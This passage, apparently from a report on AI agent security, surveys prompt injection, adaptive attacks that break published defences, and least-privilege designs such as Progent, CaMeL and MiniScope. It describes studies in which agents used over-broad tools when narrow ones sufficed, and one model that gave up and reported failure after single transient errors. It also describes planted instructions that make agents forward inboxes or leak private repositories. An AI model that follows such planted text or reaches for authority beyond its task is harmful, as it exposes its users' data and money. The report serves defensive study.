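The company may also fail to notice. A steered agent acts under its real identity, as in the Five Eyes agencies' procurement example, so the logs can look normal. Investigators would have to know what the agent read before it acted, and perhaps what it stored in its memory weeks earlier. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that incident reports should include this kind of information, along with the agent's tools and level of autonomy. They found no security reporting standard for agents.

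European law may help, but only with some systems. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, although lawmakers have postponed many of the other rules for those systems until December 2027 or later. The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Act doesn't specify that logs must record an agent's tool use or changes to its memory, and six months may be too short to investigate an attack that develops gradually.

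The Cline case shows that uncovering an attack can depend on luck. Because the project was public, Bargury could recover an issue that its author had closed and renamed within minutes and that later disappeared from GitHub. Outsiders would have no public archive to search for an agent that reads a company's private email. The person with Cline's token also drew attention to the theft by publishing a new version. Someone spying on a few particular users could have been much harder to notice.

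Publicity can also exaggerate AI's role in an attack. CyberScoop's headline accurately linked the Drift thefts to a "third-party AI agent", but the thieves never used the AI. Much of the public information about Nx comes from companies that sell security products, and attacks that involve AI are more likely to make the news. The public record therefore probably misses many quiet attacks on agents and overstates the importance of AI in some well-publicized ones.

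## What changes when the target reads and decides?

The thieves who stole Drift's tokens could have used the same method against any server that stored keys. Cline's agent had an extra weakness, because anyone who filed a bug report had a chance to influence what it did next. The older systems in this table can have permissions as broad as an agent's, but none of them acts on the meaning of a stranger's message.

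| | Domain controller | Service account | CI runner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send input | Users and machines on the network | Programs and people with its credential | Programmers, library authors and sometimes strangers | Its user, and anyone who writes something it reads |
| How predictable it is | Applies fixed rules | Usually repeats the same task | Follows a script, but runs outside code | May respond differently to the same request |
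| How broad its authority is | The whole Windows network | Often broader than its task | The build's secrets, and sometimes the company's releases | Whatever tools and accounts people connect to it |
| How long its authority lasts | Permanently | Often for years | One job, or longer with stored keys | One session to many months |
| How misuse shows in logs | Unusual sign-ins and changes, though some attacks look normal | Activity outside its routine | Unexpected releases or connections, often beside a normal build | Permitted actions under its real identity |
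| Whether it can refuse | Only requests that break its rules | No | Only jobs that fail its checks | Sometimes, if the model recognises the manipulation |

A domain controller takes requests from almost every machine in a company, but each request has a fixed form, and its wording can't change the rules the controller applies. A CI runner is more like an agent because it runs code that strangers wrote, but a company can decide in advance which libraries a build uses and pin each one to an exact copy. It can't do the same with customers' messages, and an agent that answers customers has to read whatever they send.

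Security engineers prefer to base a system's protection on a part that behaves the same way every time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a processor setting that stops a computer from running stored data as a program. Much of an agent's protection, however, depends on a model that can respond differently to the same text. Even if the model blocks a forbidden action 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the cases where it fails.

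An agent's permissions are also harder to set in advance. A backup program needs the same files every night, but a programmer might ask an agent to comment on one bug report and then summarise another. The first task requires permission to write in one comment box, and the second requires no write permission. Software could work out the right permissions for each new task, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that by then the agent may have read text from an attacker, which could influence the choice. It is easier to give the agent enough access for anything its user might ask.

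Because agents have memories, an attacker's influence can also outlast the agent's credentials. Cancelling a stolen token locks out the thief, but it doesn't remove a false note about a supplier's bank details from the agent's memory.

When an attacker steers a purchasing agent into paying a new supplier, the payment may look normal in the logs, whereas a backup account opening payroll records at noon would stand out. David C recommends keeping enough records to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. He also suggests watching for failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

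The last row of the table shows the one real advantage agents have. A model may refuse a suspicious instruction, as some victims' AI tools did in the Nx attack, whereas an administrator's stolen password works for whoever types it. The model's ability to refuse doesn't help against a thief who bypasses it.

### Instructions and data

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a website attack that programmers have understood for decades. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website builds a command by pasting whatever a visitor types into the search box. A visitor can then type something the database treats as part of the command, and may be able to read or change all the shop's records.

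The standard fix is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text only as something to look up, whatever it contains.

In December 2025, David C argued in an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous, because this fix doesn't work for language models. A model receives its input as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all become part of the same series. His example is a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model has no separate place for the CV where it would be treated only as information.

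Developers can label outside text and train the model to give it less weight than the user's request. This makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it doesn't create the firm boundary between commands and data that a database can enforce. Blocking suspicious phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword the instruction.

A model that ignored every instruction in outside material would also be much less useful. An agent learns to use a new tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is largely instructions. In another example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent summarising a bug report finds that the report depends on a second one and decides to summarise both. The user would probably be pleased, but whether such a change is welcome depends on where the instruction came from and how far it takes the agent from its task. An agent often has no reliable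 way to check the source.

SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after programmers had built many websites without protection against it. Safer defaults spread only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies will repeat this history with AI, possibly without ever getting a complete fix. OpenAI conceded that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

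This is not a reason to avoid agents altogether. Employees don't reliably separate instructions from information either, which is why phishing works, but companies still let them handle money and limit how much any one of them can approve. David C similarly advises developers to limit what an agent can do by using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He thinks the remaining risk is too high for some systems.

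### Does a more capable model protect an agent?

A more capable model may be better at noticing that a calendar invitation has no business asking for a password. It may also be better at finding the password if it doesn't notice. An attack therefore has to succeed twice:

chance of success = chance of diverting the agent × chance that the diverted agent finishes the attacker's task

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured both steps. It used working copies of GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, and of a forum like Reddit. The user gave an agent an easy task, such as commenting on a post. The attacker could post messages like any other member of the site but couldn't otherwise alter its pages.

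The attacker had 21 possible goals, such as deleting a project or changing the email address on an account. Combining each goal with two user tasks and two attack styles gave 84 tests. An AI judge decided whether the attack had diverted the agent, and a fixed rule checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

Depending on the model and its setup, attacks diverted the agent in 16% to 86% of the tests, but the agent achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The agent that used OpenAI's o1 model had the highest rates of both, with attacks diverting it in 72 of 84 tests and succeeding fully in 14. The researchers examined one of the other agents step by step and found that it often got confused and clicked on something irrelevant, and sometimes went back to the user's task.

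Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence". The agents were bad at legitimate work too. With no attacker present, the o1 agent succeeded only 21% of the time on a set of ordinary tasks from the same two sites.

That agent was diverted in 86% of the tests, and attacks succeeded in 17%. If it had been able to finish 90% of the attacker's tasks once diverted, attacks would have succeeded in 77%. To keep the success rate at 17%, its developers would have had to reduce diversions to about 19% of the tests.

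These models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have since become much more competent. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), two ordinary agents completed 55% and 67% of a revised set of similar web tasks. The tasks weren't identical to the earlier ones, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that agents' incompetence no longer offers much protection.

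Resistance has improved as well, at least to old attacks. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original WASP attacks no longer work against recent models. The researchers had to strengthen the attacks, which then succeeded about 17% of the time against an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4. WASP attacks also succeeded against the two ordinary agents in the compile-then-execute study, at rates of 25.5% and 16.2%. The agent that was better at its ordinary work had the lower rate. The two agents used different tools, so the model is only part of the explanation.

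Other tests found the opposite relationship. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two benchmarks of agents' tool use, MCPTox and MSB, in which more capable models were more vulnerable. They were better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that an agent resisted or that it lacked the ability to do what the attacker wanted. *Harness Matters* (2026) separates these explanations by pairing attacks with ordinary tasks that test whether the agent can do the work at all. It also found strong evidence that the software around a model can substantially change how secure the agent is.

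Greater capability seems to help a model resist manipulation if developers also train it to do so, but capability alone doesn't guarantee resistance. Greater capability also reliably makes a successful attack more useful to the attacker.

### Why fixed tests overstate safety

WASP used a fixed set of attacks. Many other tests do too, because a fixed set is easy to run and lets researchers compare models. But the attacks don't change in response to the defence, and a developer can train a model to resist known attacks without protecting it against new ones.

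*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much difference this makes. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

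The researchers mainly used programs that proposed attacks, scored how well each one worked, changed the best ones and tried again. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, two defences that try to keep the model focused on the user's request let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

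Filters that scan text for signs of an attack did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past a fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office requests, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

People were better attackers than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all.

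We can't infer from these results how often real attacks will succeed. The researchers gave their programs plenty of computing power and sometimes let them see how suspicious a filter rated each attempt. They were testing whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much it would cost, so they measured p in the earlier formula for a very determined attacker and left out C. A filter that stops careless attackers can still be worth having, because it makes the attack more expensive.

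### Resistance in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks came from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, across 37 scenarios in which a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as stealing data or sending money.

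With Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection switched off, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other companies' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

These figures depend heavily on which attacks are tested. When Anthropic launched an earlier model, Opus 5, it reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. The September figure for the same model was 4.8%. By then the test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the increase.

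Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to test agents that write code. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. A newer version had trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. For web browsing, Anthropic used a fixed set of attacks that testers had developed against an older model.

In this table, each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one success.

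| Test | Attempts per scenario | Special safeguards | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | Off | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) |
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | On | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | Off | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | On | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Browsing, fixed attacks | 10 | Off | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |
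| Browsing, fixed attacks | 10 | On | 0% (0 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

A stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% in the same scenarios. Anyone who had seen only the first figure would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to attack.

The safeguards in the coding tests check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They stopped most of the newer Shade's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with Fable 5.1. In the browsing tests, Anthropic added a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack on either model succeeded. This is impressive, but the attackers had only ten attempts per scenario and couldn't adapt to the new safeguards.

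Anthropic describes the coding tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them caught. But they can sometimes practise first, as Khan showed by testing his attack on a copy of Cline's project.

The results for Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret because the product sends some requests that may involve hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the newer Shade went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the requests sent to Opus 4.8, which may have contained the more dangerous attacks.

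The same tests offer little evidence that the most capable model is the safest. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but with safeguards off, the newer Shade succeeded less often against the less capable Sonnet 5, in 19.47% of attempts. When agents controlled a computer through its screen, however, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.07% against Fable 5.1 and 2.25% against Sonnet 5. The September figures predate Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

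### Two hundred attempts

Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of success each time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 200 attempts is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A defense that blocks 99.5% of attacks still gives an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. If each attempt is an email, sending 200 costs almost nothing, so a company shouldn't be very reassured by that rate.

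Real attempts are not independent, though, as the older Shade's results show. With safeguards off, 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken any given scenario, and Shade would probably have broken all 40. It broke 27, some of them easily, and failed in all 200 attempts at each of the other 13.

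VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If the attempts had been independent, the chance without safeguards would have reached 98% after 20.

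In an extreme case, an average of 0.5% could mean that one agent in 200 falls for the attack every time and the other 199 never do. An attacker who sends 200 emails to one randomly chosen agent would then have only a 0.5% chance of success, while an attacker who sends one email to each of the 200 agents would be certain to succeed once. So repeating an attack on one company can give very different results from spreading it over many companies, even with the same average.

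Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. An estimate based on the first attempt would then understate the danger. Repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice, so an attacker may prefer to practice on a private copy of the target and send the real one only the attack that works.

Thousands of agents at different companies may use the same model, so an email that fools one may fool many of the others. Anthropic warns that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. Employees can also fall for the same phishing message, but they differ more from each other than copies of one model do.

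### Which lessons carry over

The defences that transfer best from older systems work no matter how the attacker got in. A credential that expires after an hour is less useful to an attacker, whether it belongs to a backup program or an agent. Cline could have kept its release keys out of reach of the agent's job, just as other projects keep theirs away from code that strangers contribute. An agent's tools and plug-ins are ordinary software, so a company can pin them to fixed versions and check their signatures.

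Those checks don't help with the text an agent reads. A signature can prove that an email came from a real supplier, but an attacker may have taken over the supplier's account. Even an unaltered message can contain an instruction that steers the agent.

Adding a few random characters to a password can make it practically impossible to guess. No known defence against prompt injection offers comparable protection. Nasr and colleagues distinguish protection that strong from a defence that an attacker can break in a day on a cluster of processors. Training and filters have made attacks on agents harder, but the jump from 2.68% to 90.93% came only from a better-trained attacker.

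Isolation is the hardest lesson to apply. Unlike a domain controller, an agent that handles a company's correspondence has to read messages from strangers. The company can therefore isolate the most powerful permissions only by taking them away from that agent.

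## How much authority can be removed before an agent stops being useful?

A company can take away permissions that an agent's tasks never required without making the agent less useful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with its user's access token. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools, and only in that repository, so the rest of its authority is there for convenience.

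That spare authority is dangerous because strangers can write in public repositories. In a 2025 report that Parkinson and colleagues cite, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could read only the one public repository would have prevented this, and the user would still have got the summary. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve a different repository.

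A company could also remove too much authority. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) counts it as a failure of least privilege when an agent lacks access that its task needs, just as when it has too much. By this standard, an agent made harmless by removing all its access also fails.

Excess permissions long predate AI agents. A 2022 study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows found that 99.8% had more authority than they needed, and a 2023 analysis of cloud accounts found that the accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are there for emergencies, so companies couldn't safely have removed all of the other 99%. But companies seem to be setting up agents the same way. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* reports that they typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at the start, covering every tool its role might need.

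### Agents that choose the bigger tool

An agent with spare authority may use it even when nobody is attacking. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 tasks in a simulated workplace. For each task, the agent had three tools with narrow permissions and three with broader ones, and any one of them was enough to complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to record that an employee had a new manager. The narrow tools did this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. One of the broad tools used master credentials to change every company directory at once.

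The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with errors such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Most of GPT-5.2's lapses followed errors. It chose a broad tool immediately in five scenarios, after one narrow tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

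Ordinary safety training didn't reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, which cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The training targeted harmful requests, and updating an employee's manager isn't one, whichever tool the agent uses. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% while barely changing its scores on general tests.

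The researchers designed the study so that no task needed a broad tool, so we can't use the results to estimate how much authority agents could give up in real workplaces. The results do show that an agent's use of a permission is poor evidence that it needs the permission. A company that kept every permission its logs showed agents using would have kept many that the agents didn't need.

### Labels, instructions and giving up

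Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They labelled each tool with the kind of authority it used (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In some runs they also told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The table compares four of the models with and without the labels and instructions.

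| Model | Help | Used a broad tool | Finished the task | Finished without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Both | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 87.3% | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Both | 57.0% | 87.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 16.0% | 66.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Both | 2.4% | 68.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 7.9% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
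| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Both | 3.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% |

With both kinds of help, Qwen3.5 and Kimi finished about 5 percentage points fewer tasks but used narrow tools for far more of their work. GPT-5.2 improved on all three measures.

The labels alone had a much smaller effect. They halved the rate at which Qwen3.5 chose a broad tool too early, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the model still eventually used one in 73.0% of scenarios. It mostly tried the narrow tools first and switched to a broad one when they failed.

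Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used too much authority, but it finished only a fifth of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, got an error every time, and then stopped and reported the problem, though every tool would have worked on a second try. With the instruction alone, which included advice to retry, it finished 32.0%. Claude therefore scored low because it gave up early, and broader permissions were not the only way to raise its score.

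### Why the right permissions are hard to know in advance

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the permissions an agent needs change partway through. A user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. The email contains a request to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permission to read more mail and post to Slack.

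One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Like the legitimate tasks, this one requires a new permission that the agent learns about by reading an email. The agent can't finish the to-do list if the company refuses every new permission, but it will forward the inbox to the stranger if the company grants them all.

Microsoft (2026) points out that agents link actions across several systems without anyone approving each step. An administrator setting permissions would therefore have to foresee the steps an agent might take as well as the tasks it will be given.

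Existing permission systems can also be too coarse. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app specific permissions on an account, such as reading files, without giving it the password. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, notes that if a user wants an agent to send $100 to Bob, OAuth grants permission to make transfers in general. A narrower system would authorise only a $100 transfer to Bob.

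A company that limits an agent's tools may still not check how the agent uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that popular software for building agents controlled which tools an agent had but didn't authorise each use by default. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting each action's recipient and amount, the data a tool returns, and the authority an agent passes to its helpers.

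There may not be a single smallest set of permissions for a task, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues. For example, an agent might be able to find a user's flight time in either the user's calendar or the airline's confirmation email. Access to either one would be enough, and neither includes access to the other, so somebody has to decide which the user would rather expose.

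### Rules for each task

Shi and colleagues designed Progent to set an agent's permissions one task at a time. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and limits how the agent may use it. For the to-do list, the first rules would allow only a search for that email. Ordinary software then blocks any action the rules don't allow.

As the agent learns more, the model that writes its rules can propose new ones. A program called a solver then determines exactly whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones didn't. If not, Progent adopts them immediately. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict it to posting to that name. If the new rules would allow more, they need approval from a person or an automatic policy. To follow the planted instruction, the agent would need new permission to send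 email, so Progent would require approval even if the instruction had fooled the model.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

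In the main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver could therefore identify an expansion but not stop it, and the low attack success rates depended on the model writing good rules. When a person reviewed the expansions, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so most changes wouldn't have needed the reviewer's approval.

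Shi and colleagues also attacked the model that writes the rules, which raised the success rate only slightly. That is encouraging, but the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their designers' own tests. On AgentDojo, Progent let the agent use all non-sensitive read-only tools, so it removed much less of the agent's authority to read data than of its authority to change it.

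Progent checks actions, so it can't stop an attacker from getting the agent to give its user false advice. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that people can easily make mistakes when writing Progent's rules by hand.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish, rather than a language model, to decide which permissions an agent needs. It treats a scope as broader if it allows more actions. The agent submits its plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that would cover it, and the user approves any that are new. MiniScope keeps the credentials itself and checks each action before passing it on.

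Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and found that it added 1% to 7% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the smallest set of permissions instead, commercial models scored only 70% to 83% and open models 20% to 34%. They also found six real connections between agents and services that had more permissions than they needed, which is direct evidence that some companies could reduce their agents' authority without losing anything.

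Zhu and colleagues evaluated MiniScope's permissions, speed and the effort it requires from users, but not how many attacks it stops or how many tasks agents finish with it. They didn't design it to prevent prompt injection in general. If a user has let an agent send mail, a planted instruction can still make the agent send the wrong mail. MiniScope makes agents less useful mainly by interrupting the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user.

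### What an email assistant can give up

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions and follow them to send the stranger private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

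Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is similar to Willison's rule but broader. It allows an agent at most two of the following in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. It would therefore stop an agent with the first two from deleting files, which Willison's rule would allow because deleting them sends nothing to the attacker.

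Suppose a small company has an email assistant that reads all incoming mail, searches old messages and the calendar, and replies on its own. This setup breaks both rules, and the company can fix it in three ways.

| What the company removes | What the assistant can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Write and send messages at the user's request, using trusted records | Answer new customers or search the whole inbox |
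| Private data | Answer general questions from public information | Use past messages, contacts or the calendar |
| Sending and making changes | Sort and summarise mail, and draft replies | Reply, book meetings or delete messages on its own |

The company could limit the assistant to mail from colleagues, but strangers' text could still get in, because colleagues forward messages from outside and an attacker may take over a colleague's account. Strangers also wrote many of the old messages. An assistant that strictly excluded strangers' text would have to ignore most of the inbox, which is what most people want help with.

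Without access to private data, the assistant would work well for a museum that gets 200 emails a week about its opening hours, but it would be nearly useless to a lawyer. The museum would still have to start a new session for each message, because one visitor's email may contain details that another visitor shouldn't see.

The third option probably sacrifices the least usefulness for most people. The assistant still does the reading and most of the writing, and the user checks each draft and presses "send". But nobody gets a reply while the user is asleep, and a user who has to check 100 drafts a day hasn't saved as much time as the company hoped. An attacker could still plant a false bank account number in a draft and hope the user doesn't notice.

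So an email assistant can follow either rule and remain useful, but it can't do everything that makes a fully independent assistant attractive. The two rules are also rather blunt, because they treat a session as equally dangerous whether the agent can message anyone or only the user's accountant.

### A price for extra authority

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, which treats the Rule of Two as a fixed limit and charges the agent for extra authority within it. The agent starts each task with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within a range its owner sets. It pays for them from a budget that slowly refills. The agent's planner can see the prices, so it can choose a cheaper route or return a permission early. Separate software enforces the budget and time limits, even if the agent ignores the prices.

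The basic price per minute is:

cost = closeness factor × total power of the borrowed permissions

In the paper's example, permission to read has a power of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. The closeness factor is 1.5 if the session already has one of the Rule of Two's three elements and 3 if it has two. The software always refuses the third.

Suppose the coding assistant has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read issues written by strangers, so it has one of the three elements. Borrowing permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing permission to write as well adds a second element, so the rate for both permissions rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the assistant borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start, it would use 240 units.

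A careful agent would read for six minutes, work out what was wrong, and only then ask for permission to write. The price would now be 14 units a minute, because the system adds a surcharge for repeated requests. The agent would still fix the build, in another six minutes, and then return both permissions, having spent 93 units. It would have held permission to write for only those last six minutes.

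Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an attack with a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed access to eight private repositories before it had too little budget left to borrow another. It never got permission to publish, because that would have given the session all three elements. The system keeps a record of what a session has read, so the agent couldn't get permission by first returning its access to the repositories.

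This memory also blocks some legitimate work. For example, a programmer may want the agent to move code from a private repository to a public one after the agent has read a stranger's bug report. The owner would have to make an exception, or let a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a new session. An attacker could also stop the agent from working by using up its budget.

The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the idea, and it does not measure how well real agents would do. The experiment with 544 scenarios tested only the visible prices, without a budget or enforcement. The results support both the idea that agents respond to prices and the decision to enforce the limits separately.

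### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what a stranger's text can make an agent do. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's latest invoice. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. The program would find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount and bank account, and make the payment.

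A second model reads the email and extracts the details, but has no access to tools. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, nothing happens, because the plan doesn't include forwarding anything. The attacker could still change the account number, so CaMeL also records where each piece of information came from and who may read it. Before each action, ordinary software checks those records against the company's rules. A rule might accept account numbers only from the company's list of suppliers, not from emails.

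This serves some of the same functions as Hardy's access tickets and avoids the difficulty of using them with agents, because the model that makes the plan never receives the email.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and that agents perform their tasks about as well as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than three simpler defences on the same benchmark, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". However, Shi and colleagues, who have a competing design, note that CaMeL reduces usefulness and requires developers to rebuild the agent. The security result is persuasive because the protection doesn't depend on a model spotting the attack.

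How much usefulness an agent loses under CaMeL depends heavily on the task. CaMeL suits the plumber's invoice, where the steps are clear before anyone opens the email, but not "carry out my to-do list", where the steps are in the email and CaMeL doesn't let the email's contents shape the plan. The agent could summarise the list, and the user could then turn each item into a new request. Progent can add the new steps during the task, but someone has to decide whether to approve them.

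*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. A better planner could prepare for more possibilities, such as a missing invoice or a supplier with two accounts. But it would still have to plan without seeing the requests in unread emails.

### What agents can reach through one another

A company can also divide the work between agents. One agent reads suppliers' emails and puts the invoices in a queue, but can't pay anyone. Another reads the queue and makes the payments without ever opening an email. If the queue accepts free text, though, an instruction that a supplier planted in an email can still reach the agent that pays.

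Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that companies should therefore look at what agents can reach by influencing one another, as well as at each agent's own permissions. The theory, published in July 2026, starts by measuring how far apart two resources are in a company. The formula is:

distance = sensitivity factor × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources. The company has depth 0, its divisions depth 1, and their departments depth 2. The sensitivity factor runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive, and the formula uses the higher of the two resources' factors.

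Suppose two resources have only the whole company in common, and the factor is 2. The distance between them is 2 × 2^−1 = 1, the largest possible. If another pair belongs to the same department at depth 2 and the factor is 1.5, the distance is 1.5 × 2^−5, or about 0.047. An agent that can act on the first pair therefore spans about 21 times the distance of an agent that can act on the second.

Each extra level of shared organisation divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it. Two ordinary resources in different divisions are therefore always further apart than two highly sensitive ones in the same division.

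Parisel then maps which agents can influence others. One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The map includes a link only if the permissions involved span at least a distance the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach through these links.

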